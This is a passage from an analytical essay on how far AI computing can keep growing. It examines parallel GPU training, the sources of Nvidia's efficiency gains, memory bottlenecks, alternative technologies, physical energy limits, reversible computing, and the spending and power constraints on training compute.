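Engineers divide this work among GPUs in three main ways, and large training runs use all three. In data parallelism, every GPU holds a copy of the network and processes different examples, and the GPUs combine their updates after each batch. Tensor parallelism splits a layer's table of weights into strips, one per GPU. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs, and each GPU passes its output to the next.

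Nvidia reported that Facebook's engineers used the first method in 2017 to cut the training time of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, from 29 hours on eight GPUs to one hour on 256, with no loss of accuracy. They enlarged the batch from 256 images to 8,192, so each GPU still handled 32 images per step while the number of steps fell 32-fold. As in Gustafson's reply, the additional GPUs were used to work on a bigger problem at each step.

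Training was 29 times faster with 32 times as many GPUs, an efficiency of 91%. Amdahl's formula then gives a sequential share of about 0.33%, which would limit the total speed-up to 300 times the original machine's speed and the training time to a minimum of roughly six minutes. But engineers can reduce the sequential share. In 2019 a Fujitsu team trained the same network in about 75 seconds on 2,048 newer GPUs, with batches ten times larger than Facebook's.

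### Where parallel training runs into limits

Combining the updates takes time, and this delay takes up a larger share of each training step as chips get faster. Suppose a step takes 9 seconds of calculation and 1 second of communication. Chips that calculate ten times as fast cut the step from 10 seconds to 1.9, so training speeds up only 5.3-fold and the chips are idle more than half the time. TOP500, which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers, described this problem in 2017 when IBM trained a network on 256 GPUs. IBM's Hillery Hunter told InfoQ (2017) that her team had reached 95% scaling efficiency, compared with a previous record of 89%.

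Clusters have since grown to tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and communication between the GPUs has had to improve too. In a lecture in Singapore (transcribed as Dally, 2026, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*), Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally described network switches that add up the GPUs' updates as they pass through. This halves the traffic, because the GPUs no longer need separate rounds of messages to collect the numbers and share the sums.

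In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024), Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated how far such engineering can go. They modelled the fastest way to arrange a three-month training run on GPUs of the time. Above about 10²⁸ operations, roughly a hundred times the largest run then known, the GPUs would spend a growing share of their time waiting for data. Above about 10³¹, the run could not be finished in three months, however many GPUs the developer bought.

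The second limit comes from the time messages take to travel, as a rough calculation shows. By a common rule of thumb, a run of 10³¹ operations would process about 6 quadrillion tokens (words or parts of words). In batches of 4 million tokens, that is about 1.4 billion updates, one after another. A three-month run lasts about 8 million seconds, which leaves 5.5 milliseconds per update. In that time, signals have to pass through every layer of the network and back, and between GPUs at many of the layers. More GPUs would shorten the calculation in each layer but not the time a message takes to arrive.

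Erdil and Schneider-Joseph acknowledge that larger batches, or networks with fewer and wider layers, could raise both limits considerably. Chips can also communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results. A 2025 follow-up study found that it still worked on models of up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable weights), far smaller than the largest models. The communication limit is therefore real but hard to estimate, and it depends on how well future networks learn from very large batches.

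### Where Nvidia's thousandfold gain came from

Parallel training spreads work over more chips, which costs more money. The Virtual Moore's Law also needs each chip to improve, and on that point Nvidia has a slogan of its own. At a conference in 2018, Huang said that his GPUs had sped up molecular simulations 25-fold in five years while Moore's law would have given tenfold, and he announced "a new law", according to The Chip Letter's *There’s a new law going on*. Journalists called it Huang's law. (Tenfold in five years is House's 18-month doubling. Moore's own two-year doubling gives less than sixfold.)

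Dally has twice broken the gain into factors. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), he compares the K20X of 2012, which performed 3.94 trillion operations per second, with the H100, which reaches 4,000 trillion. His Singapore lecture extends the comparison to Blackwell, the next generation, and gives a 5,000-fold gain in twelve years. He gave no number for complex instructions in the lecture, so the 13 in the table is the total gain divided by the other factors.

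| Source of the gain | 2012 to H100 | 2012 to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats with fewer bits | 16 | 32 |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 | about 13 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2 | 2 |
| Two dies sold as one GPU | – | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 5,000 |

The largest gain comes from calculating with shorter numbers. To multiply two numbers, a circuit combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, as in long multiplication. Halving the number of bits in each therefore cuts the work to about a quarter. Dally's slides give the energy for multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers as 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and for two 8-bit ones as 0.2, a ratio of about 16.

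Neural networks can work with low-precision numbers because small errors in millions of weights mostly cancel out. But four bits can represent only 16 different values, so Nvidia needed two tricks. The first is to limit the range those values cover. Most weights lie close to zero, but if a few reach ±0.8, spreading 16 values over the whole range leaves gaps of about 0.1 between them. Cutting the range off at ±0.2 narrows the gaps to 0.025, as fine as two extra bits would make them, but this misrepresents a few outliers. The second trick is to give every group of 16 numbers its own scale factor. The scale factor takes up 8 bits, so each "4-bit" number uses 4.5 bits on average.

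Complex instructions also save energy, because each one does more arithmetic for the same amount of preparation. Before a GPU can calculate anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers, which uses about 30 picojoules in Dally's example. A single multiplication and addition uses 1.5 picojoules, so 95% of the energy used to go on preparation. In 2017 Nvidia introduced an instruction that multiplies two small tables of numbers, doing 64 multiplications and 64 additions at once. It uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic and still only 30 for preparation. The energy per multiply-and-add falls from 31.5 picojoules to about 2.2, a 14-fold reduction.

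Sparsity means leaving out multiplications by zero. After training, many weights are so small that engineers can set them to zero and retrain the rest to compensate. Zeros in irregular positions slow a chip down, and Dally spent four or five years on designs that failed. The design that worked allows at most two non-zero weights in every group of four, so the chip can always skip two of every four multiplications. This doubles the peak speed, but only for networks pruned in this pattern.

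The last two factors are the manufacturing process and the number of dies. Dally measures the process by performance per watt, which tripled between the processes labelled 28 and 4 nanometres. Blackwell gains another factor of two because Nvidia now sells two full-size dies as one GPU, which Dally described as having "kind of cheated a little bit".

### Which of these gains can happen again?

The move from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and going from 4 bits to 1 would take two more. Those two should also bring smaller gains, because once multiplication needs few resources, other operations account for most of what the chip uses. In Dally's figures, the first two halvings gave a factor of four each and the third a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) compares chips with their own 32-bit speed and finds average gains of 13-fold at 8 bits and 18-fold at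 4 bits, so the last halving added only about 40%.

Researchers disagree about how few bits per number a network can use. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar et al., 2024) estimated from small models that training uses hardware most efficiently at around 7 or 8 bits. A year later, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter language model mostly in its 4-bit format and got almost the same test scores as with 8 bits. A Microsoft team has built language models whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. These matched ordinary models at about 3 billion parameters, though nobody has shown this for the largest systems. Dally expects numbers "quite a bit less than four bits" and points out that clever coding can average less than one bit per symbol.

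Complex instructions can improve efficiency little further, because preparing them now takes about 11% of the energy, and removing that entirely would improve efficiency by only about 12%. Sparsity might double speed again if networks still worked with one weight in four, and chips could also skip zeros in the data passing through the network. The manufacturing process can keep improving at the slow rate of the past decade. Chipmakers can also add more dies, but buyers have to pay for them.

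Two doublings account for most of the fivefold gain from the H100 to Blackwell: one came from using half as many bits for each number, and the other from using twice as much silicon. The manufacturing process added a further improvement of about 20%. Long-term growth is much slower when the number format is held fixed. An H100 performs about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, 17 times as many as the K20X ten years earlier. That is a doubling every two and a half years, close to the 2.3-year doubling time that Epoch AI found across 45 AI chips.

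Nvidia's Rubin chip weakens the case that the gains are nearly over. Nvidia presented Rubin, Blackwell's successor, in January 2026 and claims it can train networks 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell in the same 4-bit format, with only 1.6 times as many transistors. Rubin uses more power, and the speedup is a peak figure that Nvidia supplied. But the gain didn't require shorter numbers, so designers evidently still had room to devote more of the chip to the arithmetic that AI uses.

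Someone in the Singapore audience asked whether AI could get another ten-million-fold increase in computing to match the one between 2012 and 2024. Dally replied that it could if Nvidia kept doubling performance every generation, but admitted that "some of the easy things have been mined". Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law* reports the same confidence. But only a factor of 5,000 in the first increase came from improvements to the individual GPU, and the other factor of 2,000 came from running more GPUs at once.

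### The critics' general case

Specialised chips became attractive partly because power limits held back general-purpose ones. After Dennard scaling failed, each generation still doubled the number of transistors, but the energy each one needed fell by perhaps 30%. Running all of them at the old speed would therefore take 1.4 times as much power (2 × 0.7). If the cooling system can't remove more heat, only about 71% of the transistors can work at once, and after two generations only about half can. Engineers call the idle part dark silicon.

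*Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh et al., 2011) forecast that more than half of a chip would have to stay powered off at the 8-nanometre generation, and that adding cores would make typical parallel programs only 7.9 times as fast by 2024. Doubling in each of the five generations would have made them 32 times as fast. The paper was right that extra cores would not restore the old pace for ordinary processors. GPUs avoided the forecast limit by replacing flexible cores with circuits that do one kind of arithmetic using far less energy per operation, a change the paper did not cover.

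*The Accelerator Wall*, by Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff (2019), examines how long specialisation can keep improving performance. They collected data on thousands of chips and separated the gains due to specialisation from those that newer transistors would bring to any design. Bitcoin-mining chips are a clear example because they repeat one fixed calculation. After miners had switched to dedicated chips, speed per unit of area rose several hundredfold, but nearly all of that gain came from better transistors. A designer can find the best circuit for a fixed task fairly quickly, and after that only better manufacturing can improve it.

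This seems to conflict with Dally, who credits manufacturing with a factor of 3 out of 5,000. Part of the difference is that Dally counts only the improvement in energy efficiency. The K20X had about 7 billion transistors, the H100 has 80 billion and Blackwell has 208 billion, about thirty times as many as the K20X. Without that increase, the chips would not have had room for the large blocks of circuitry that carry out the complex instructions, so the factor of 3 understates manufacturing's contribution.

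AI also differs from Bitcoin because the task keeps changing. Researchers invent networks that need fewer operations or work with shorter numbers, which gives chip designers something new to specialise for. That puts the wall further off for AI chips but makes narrow designs risky. Dally cites a 2024 model by the Chinese company DeepSeek that relates words to each other in an unusual way. It would have made obsolete a chip with the older method wired in.

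In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021), Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth argue that for decades sales in one common market paid for better processors, which benefited every user, and that specialised chips break up this market. A specialised chip is worth designing only if enough buyers share the cost, and fewer buyers are needed when general processors improve slowly. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that a chip 100 times as fast as a general one needed about 83,000 buyers when general processors improved by 48% a year, but only about 15,000 at 8% a year.

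Tasks suit specialised chips if they are parallel, regular, economical with memory and tolerant of low precision. Neural networks meet all four conditions. Tasks that don't, or that have too few users to pay for a chip, stay on general-purpose processors, which improve more slowly because their best customers have moved to specialised chips. The flat price-performance of CPUs since 2015 fits this account. This difference in progress may not matter much for the singularity argument, because AI runs on the chips that are improving faster, but it does matter for Klien and Kurzweil, who each present a single curve for all computing.

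Klien does give one good example of a large gain from design alone. He noted that Nvidia got about 50% more performance between two successive chip generations, Kepler and Maxwell, while both used the same 28-nanometre process. But to sustain an 18-month doubling without better manufacturing, designers would have to raise performance by 59% every year.

### How much can better software add?

The most optimistic estimate concerns programs rather than chips. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020), Charles Leiserson, Neil Thompson and colleagues argue that programmers neglected efficiency while hardware kept getting faster, and that making programs more efficient could replace some of the performance gains Moore's law used to provide. They wrote a program to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 tables of numbers on an 18-core computer, then improved it step by step.

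| Version of the program | Running time | Gain over previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Python, a convenient but slow language | 25,552 seconds (7 hours) | – |
| Java | 2,373 seconds | 10.8 times |
| C, which runs closer to the hardware | 543 seconds | 4.4 times |
| Work shared among the cores | 69.8 seconds | 7.8 times |
| Tables split into blocks that fit in fast memory | 3.80 seconds | 18.4 times |
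| Several numbers handled per instruction | 1.10 seconds | 3.5 times |
| Instructions chosen by hand | 0.41 seconds | 2.7 times |

The last version of the program runs more than 60,000 times as fast as the first on the same hardware. Sharing the work among 18 cores gave less than half the ideal speed-up. The biggest single gain came from arranging the work to use fast memory.

At 18 months per doubling, hardware would need almost 24 years to deliver the same improvement. But the final program already runs at about 40% of the computer's theoretical peak, so further tuning could make it at most 2.5 times as fast. Leiserson and colleagues expect gains from software to come irregularly, one program at a time, and to shrink as programmers get to know each problem better, so steady doubling is the wrong model for these gains.

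AI software also has less room for speedup than most software, because it mainly multiplies tables of numbers, and experts have tuned that operation for years. Even a slow Python program for AI normally uses fast library code for the arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that AI training achieves between 20% and 70% of peak speed, so it could run at most 1.4 to 5 times faster on the same chips.

Each new chip reopens the gap between specified and actual performance. Dally says that when the H100 came out, six months of tuning made it 2.5 to 3 times as fast on an industry benchmark. Before that, software alone had made the older A100 up to 2.5 times as fast. These are large improvements for someone who already owns the chips. But they bring a chip closer to its specification, so counting both the specification and the tuning as progress would count the same gain twice. New training algorithms count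 separately because they reduce the amount of arithmetic needed.

### Moving the data

Blocking the tables helped so much in that example because fetching a number takes far more energy than using it. By Dally's figures, multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 3.7 picojoules. Reading one 32-bit number takes 5 picojoules from a small memory beside the circuit, about 50 from a large memory across the chip, and 640 from a separate memory chip. Almost all of the energy used in reading goes into driving signals along wires rather than into the memory cell itself.

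One of Klien's five developments was "lightning-fast data", and storage did get faster. He noted that the newest flash drives had six times the bandwidth of the older type. Samsung's best consumer drive read about 3.5 gigabytes per second in 2016 and nearly 15 in 2025, doubling about every four years. His other example, Intel's Optane drives, left the market after Intel abandoned the technology in 2022. Keeping everything in working memory, as IBM's Watson did when it won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, has become routine for AI.

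The bottleneck has moved to the connection between working memory and the processor. Epoch AI found that the speed of AI chips doubled every 2.3 years between 2010 and 2023, while their memory bandwidth doubled about every four. At those rates, calculation becomes about 20 times as fast in ten years, and memory 5 or 6 times as fast. Standard connections between chips and the rest of the computer improved even more slowly, from 32 gigabytes per second in 2011 to 128 in 2023. Nvidia's own links between GPUs were seven times as fast as that before Nvidia doubled their speed for Blackwell.

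Whether this matters depends on how often a program reuses each number. If a chip can perform C operations per second and its memory supplies B bytes per second, a program needs at least C/B operations per byte to keep the chip busy. For Nvidia's M40 of 2015, the ratio was 7 trillion to 288 billion, or 24 operations per byte. For the H100 at 8 bits, it is about 600. Training meets this requirement because it applies each weight to a whole batch of examples.

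A language model can read a long question in parallel because all the words are already there, but it has to write its answer one token at a time because each new token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip reads all the weights it needs and uses each for one multiplication and one addition. At 8 bits per weight, that is two operations per byte read, so an H100 with a single user would reach about 0.3% of its peak speed. It would need around 300 users at once to keep its arithmetic units busy.

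Users wait longer for answers when memory is slow, because the model's weights must be read from memory for each token. A model with 400 billion weights of 4 bits each takes up 200 gigabytes. Reading them takes 20 milliseconds at 10 terabytes per second, the figure Dally gives for Blackwell, which limits the answer to 50 tokens per second. Splitting the model over ten GPUs could raise that to 500 if messages between the GPUs took no time. According to Dally, Nvidia's systems generate about 250 tokens per second for one user, and the company wants to reach 2,500 to 5,000.

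Amdahl's law applies here too, and more strongly than in any other part of AI. Reasoning models make the sequential part longer because they write out long intermediate steps before they answer. A company with a thousand times as many GPUs can serve a thousand times as many people, but it can't speed up a single chain of reasoning by the same factor.

Designers have several ways to ease the problem. Shorter numbers reduce both the arithmetic and the memory traffic. Many recent models activate only a fraction of their weights for each token. Cerebras, an American company, sells a wafer-sized chip with 44 gigabytes of memory on the same silicon, which avoids the slow connection for models small enough to fit. By Nvidia's figures, Rubin has 2.8 times the memory bandwidth of Blackwell, an unusually large increase for one generation. Its training speed grew by even more, so the gap Epoch AI described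 is still widening for high-end chips.

### Analog, optical and quantum machines

Optimists sometimes reply that another technology will replace digital silicon, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Three alternatives have received the most attention for AI.

An analog chip stores each weight as an electrical conductance. Applying a voltage that represents an input produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, which multiplies the input by the weight. Joining the wires adds the currents. The weights never move, which directly addresses the memory problem. In 2023, IBM showed a chip of this kind with about 35 million such memory cells and used it for speech recognition. However, conductances drift, currents are noisy, and converting signals between analog and digital form uses much of the energy saved.

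Optical processors do similar sums with light. In 2025 the American company Lightmatter reported in *Nature* that its optical processor ran standard language and image networks with nearly the accuracy of digital chips. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts. An H100 performs about 990 trillion on 700 watts, so it is 15 times as fast and about 70% more efficient. AI systems already use light to carry data between servers.

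Quantum computers use the behaviour of very small systems to solve certain problems in far fewer steps. No practical way is known for them to multiply large tables of ordinary numbers faster, partly because loading billions of weights into a quantum machine would take more time than the calculation saves. No quantum computer is known to have trained or run a competitive AI model. According to a summary of his Singapore lecture, Dally dismissed computing without silicon as not yet competitive. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but there is no competitive non-silicon product on sale.

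## What limits further growth: physics, power or money?

No other technology is ready to replace digital silicon, so further growth has to come from better silicon chips or more of them. Physics limits how little energy a chip can use for each calculation, but the money and electricity needed to add chips are likely to run short long before chips reach that limit.

### How far chips are from the physical minimum

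In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information always releases heat. Erasing a bit puts it in a single state, whether it was 0 or 1 before. The disorder lost from the memory has to reappear in the surroundings as heat. The minimum is kT ln 2 per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

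Nvidia's GB300, one of the main AI chips in use in 2026, performs up to 15 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second on about 1,400 watts. Each operation therefore takes 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, more than 30 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit.

An operation here is one multiplication or addition and involves far more than one bit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that even an ideal chip would switch 30 to 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation. If the GB300 switched that many, each switch would use about 10,000 to a million times the minimum energy.

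Ho and his co-authors at Epoch AI studied how much of this gap engineers could close with conventional chips. They defined these as digital chips that store information as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and turn nearly all the energy used in each switching operation into heat. This definition excludes analog, optical and reversible machines, as well as Kurzweil's carbon nanotubes.

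The model includes two uses of energy, switching transistors and charging wires. The energy for switching is the energy per switch times the number of switches. In the model, each switch uses 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum, because a bit held with less energy would flip at random too often. The energy for charging wires is C × L × N × V², where C is the capacitance per unit of length, L the average length of a wire, N the number of wires charged per operation and V the voltage. Leakage was small enough to ignore.

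The table compares recent chips with the industry's 2022 roadmap and with the middle of the ranges in the model. The last row is calculated from the others.

| | Recent chips | Roadmap to 2037 | Middle of the model's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 0.7 volts | 0.6 volts | 0.245 volts |
| Capacitance per centimetre of wire | 2 picofarads | 2 picofarads | 0.63 picofarads |
| Wire per transistor | 240 nanometres | 190 nanometres | 49 nanometres |
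| Reduction in energy per wire | – | 1.7-fold | about 130-fold |

Most of the possible improvement lies beyond anything the industry had planned. Lowering the voltage would help most, but leakage already stopped designers from lowering it quickly when Dennard scaling ended. At the theoretical minimum of 36 millivolts, a transistor carries only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the energy savings.

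Ho and colleagues drew random values from their ranges many times and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of a factor of five in either direction. They divided this limit by 16 to convert it to 16-bit operations, which put it at about 207 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100. Real chips have gained less than a factor of 16 from using shorter numbers. The 4-bit limit is about 440 times the GB300's efficiency at 4-bit operations.

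In Epoch AI's data for 2010 to 2023, the energy efficiency of AI chips doubled every three years. A 207-fold gain is nearly eight doublings, so at that pace, starting from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the limit in about 2045. If the 207-fold estimate is off by a factor of five, the date moves by seven years. The true limit may be closer, because the model includes the short wires inside a calculating circuit but not the much longer connections to separate memory chips.

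### Electricity sets a floor under the price

Energy also limits how cheap computing can get. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the chip were free, the cost of computing with it would fall only 11-fold. If it were also 207 times as energy-efficient, the cost would fall about 2,300-fold.

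That is a little over eleven doublings, which would run out around 2040 at the Virtual Moore's Law rate of one every 18 months. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers could add at most four more doublings and delay that to about 2046. "The foreseeable future" in Klien's forecast could therefore last about two decades, but only if chips also became almost free.

This floor is a bigger problem for Kurzweil's forecasts. In his 2001 essay he expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10²⁶ calculations per second around 2049, twice the figure in his 2005 appendix. That would require a different kind of chip, because at the central estimate of what conventional chips can achieve, a machine that fast would draw about 43 gigawatts, roughly the output of forty nuclear reactors, and use more than $4 million of electricity an hour.

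### Reversible computing

In a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, partly reprinted in Alan's *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*, Kurzweil agrees with critics that limits exist but says "they're not very limiting". He estimates that a one-kilogram computer could perform 10⁴² calculations per second without getting hot, 10¹⁶ times the capacity of all human brains. For the whole universe he gets 10⁹⁰ calculations per second, which he says matches the work of the physicist Seth Lloyd. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd derives limits from the laws of physics alone. A device's energy limits how fast it can calculate, and the number of states it can be in limits how much information it can hold.

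If Kurzweil's one-kilogram computer erased one bit per calculation, it would give off 3 × 10²¹ watts, about 17,000 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. His estimate therefore depends on reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits. *The Physical Limits of Computing* also proposes reversible computing as a way around some physical limits, but it puts many of those limits "only a few decades away", while Kurzweil allowed a couple of centuries.

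An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. If the output is 0, any of three inputs could have produced it, so the gate has destroyed information. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. After copying the final answer, the computer can run the steps backwards to undo its intermediate results instead of erasing them. This takes extra processors and memory.

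The chip also has to change its voltages gradually. Charging a wire of capacitance C abruptly to voltage V turns ½CV² of energy into heat. Charging it gradually over a time t, through a resistance R, loses only about (RC/t) × CV². Taking twice as long halves the loss, and the chip can recover the rest of the energy for the next step. Because today's chips use so much more energy than Landauer's minimum, nearly all the early savings would come from gradual charging.

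### Hanson's slowdown

In *Slowing Computer Gains* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson points out that once energy limits computing, any gain from more and smaller gates has to be split between running more operations and running the gates more slowly.

By the formula for gradual charging, a gate that runs at half speed does half as many operations and uses half as much energy for each, so it draws a quarter of the power. Four such gates draw as much power as one gate at full speed and do twice as much work. With a fixed power supply, doubling the computing therefore takes four times as many gates. If the number of gates that a dollar buys doubles every two years, computing doubles only every four years.

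Hanson expected growth to slow in steps. The switch to parallel programming had already slowed it, and he expected three-dimensional chips to slow it again, followed by reversible designs in the 2030s. He still doubted that the rate of useful gains would fall by more than a factor of four over the next fifty years. For brain simulation, which suits parallel machines, he doubted it would fall by much more than a factor of two. He based these factors on his own judgement, not a model.

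He expected the energy per gate operation to reach Landauer's minimum around 2035, which looks early. Chips still use at least 10,000 times the minimum, and with efficiency doubling every three years, closing that gap would take another forty years. But designers would have reason to switch before then, because conventional chips should stop improving while their energy use is still well above the minimum.

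### Where reversible chips stand

The most advanced effort in reversible computing is at Vaire, a London start-up. In May 2025 the company said early tests suggested it could halve the electricity needed for many computations (Kahn 2025, *Fortune*). Clarke's *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* traces the same percentage to simulations of a single circuit, a resonator that moves energy back and forth. That August, the company's Ice River test chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

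Michael Frank, a scientist at Vaire who built reversible test systems at MIT in the 1990s, says Ice River is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recovers energy. Neither saves much energy without the other. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs another computing company, told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it.

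A 30% saving makes a chip about 1.4 times as efficient, a gain that conventional AI chips achieve in about a year and a half. Vaire aims to build an AI processor nearly 4,000 times as efficient as an ordinary one, according to eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*. That processor would have to be about 2,800 times as efficient as Ice River.

Another problem is that reversible chips are slower. FirstPrinciples, a science website, notes that slower, cooler chips can sit closer together without overheating. But Aatmesh Shrivastava, an engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that adding more chips to make up for lost speed raises the cost. A reversible chip could therefore cut electricity bills while making price-performance worse.

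Vaire says on its website that its staff believe all computation will be reversible in 15 years. Nobody sells a reversible processor that competes with Nvidia's, so reversible computing is still a research programme with one encouraging test.

### How much of AI's growth comes from better chips

The physical limits leave room for many more doublings, but better chips explain only part of the recent growth in computing for AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the training compute of the largest models grew 4.2-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.6 to 4.9. The length of the longest training runs also grew 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance grows 1.49-fold a year.

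Training compute is the computing power bought per dollar, times the dollars spent on machines, times how long the machines run. Training compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year. Dividing that by the yearly growth in the two factors other than spending, 1.49 and 1.4, leaves 2.0, so spending on machines must have roughly doubled every year. Because the factors multiply, the last column of the table shows each one's share of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

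| Source of growth in training compute | Growth per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More computing per dollar | 1.49-fold | 28% |
| Longer training runs | 1.4-fold | 23% |
| More money spent on machines | 2.0-fold | 49% |
| Total | 4.2-fold | 100% |

The split is approximate because the price data start in 2023, after most of the period covered by the training compute data. If we use the ends of both 90% intervals, the share from price-performance could be from 19% to 40%. If training compute grew fivefold a year, as in faster estimates, spending on machines would have to grow 2.4-fold a year.

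Pilz and colleagues provide a separate check. They collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers and fitted trends to those that ranked among the ten fastest when they started running. From 2019 to early 2025, the performance of these machines grew 2.5-fold a year, the cost of their hardware grew 1.9-fold and their power needs grew 2.0-fold. The growth in cost nearly matches the doubling in the table. The number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, but newer chips also cost more.

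Supercomputer performance grew 2.5-fold a year and cost grew 1.9-fold, so performance per dollar grew only 1.3-fold a year, doubling every two and a half years. This is slower than Epoch AI's figure, probably because the supercomputer data end before Nvidia's Blackwell chips became common. The cost data are also rough, and Pilz and colleagues expect 90% of their estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost.

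Company-owned machines do nearly all the large training runs, and their speed, measured in whichever number format is fastest, grew 3.0-fold a year. Together with runs lasting 1.4 times longer each year, this accounts for the 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute. The lower figure of 2.5-fold annual growth in machine speed would account for only 3.5-fold.

### How long budgets can keep doubling

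Longer training runs will stop helping first. If runs keep getting 1.4 times longer each year, the largest will last 16 months by 2030. A developer who waits can use better chips and algorithms, so a run that takes too long may be overtaken by one that started later. Developers could also get a one-time gain, equal to about a year and a half of growth, by using a whole supercomputer for one run. The largest company supercomputers have consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed, although companies also use them for experiments and to serve customers.

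Spending can grow for longer, but it can't outgrow the economy indefinitely. The most expensive AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had about $7 billion of hardware. If the cost of the leading machine grew 1.9-fold a year, it would reach $200 billion in 2030 and roughly $32 trillion by about 2038, as much as the American economy produces in a year.

Kurzweil's double exponential has the same weakness, since it depends on spending growing without limit. The limit on spending didn't matter much while computing was a small part of the economy, but at recent growth rates it would matter within years.

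Total spending is already large. Pilz and colleagues note that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and Amazon's cloud business more than $100 billion. For 2026, Tom's Hardware put the planned capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. That is about 2.3% of American output, though it includes some buildings and equipment unrelated to AI. Four more years of 77% growth would bring it to $7 trillion, more than a fifth of current American output.

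When budgets and run lengths stop growing, training compute will grow only as fast as price-performance. The next thousandfold increase would take less than five years at 4.2-fold growth a year, but 17 years at 1.49-fold. Total computing can therefore grow much faster than the Virtual Moore's Law for some years and then slow to about its pace. Projections that extend the AI boom of the early 2020s into the 2030s mostly assume that spending will keep growing as it has.

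### Power, memory and factories

Companies may run short of electricity before they run short of money. The leading supercomputer needed 13 megawatts in 2019 and about 300 in March 2025. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if this trend continues, the leading machine will need about 1 gigawatt in mid-2027 and 9 gigawatts in 2030, equal to the output of nine nuclear reactors. They expect power to be the main constraint on the largest machines.

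The trend has continued so far. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts, close to the level projected for the following summer. But the wider grid is under strain. In December 2025 PJM, which runs the largest American power grid, secured about 6.6 gigawatts less generating capacity for 2027–28 than its reliability target required.

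The main difficulty with power is the years it takes to get permits and build power stations and transmission lines, not the price. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 9 gigawatts would cost about $8 billion a year, while $200 billion of hardware spread over five years costs $40 billion a year. Solar power is limited by the equipment to collect and deliver it, not by the supply of sunlight. Kurzweil argued that the world could meet all its energy needs in 2030, which he put at 30 trillion watts, by capturing 0.03% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. In 2024, solar panels produced an average of about a quarter of a trillion watts, less than 1% of the 30 trillion.

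Developers can get around a local power shortage by training one model at several sites, as Google reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. This makes power easier to find but doesn't reduce the total needed. A company whose total power supply stopped growing could increase its computing only by using more efficient machines. Pilz and colleagues found that efficiency improved 1.34-fold a year, doubling every 2.4 years, which is much slower than the 18-month rate.

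Chip supply looks less restrictive for any single project. The leading supercomputer would need about two million chips in 2030, which Pilz and colleagues estimate at 1% to 27% of that year's production. The range is wide because they don't know how fast factories will expand.

Memory was already scarce in 2026, as the rise in flash prices showed. AI's demand for high-bandwidth memory also strains the supply of ordinary DRAM. According to Micron, an American memory maker, high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as standard DRAM, so every factory line that switches to it produces fewer bits. New factories can end the shortage, but they take years to build. Until then, a lack of memory can limit computing even when processors are available.

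A leading-edge processor factory costs more than $20 billion. TSMC budgeted $65 billion for its first three in Arizona and in 2025 raised its planned investment there to $165 billion, to add three more factories, two packaging plants and a research centre. The cost of a factory has doubled about every four years, which is a rise of about 19% a year. If that continues, chipmakers can manage it while AI sales grow much faster, but if sales growth slowed to the pace of the wider economy, they would have to build new generations less often or share the cost among fewer companies.

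### Can AI pay for its own growth?

Optimists reply that the money available for AI can grow. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment produces better AI, which attracts more users, whose payments fund further investment. They add that growth can continue only if AI creates enough economic value to justify the cost.

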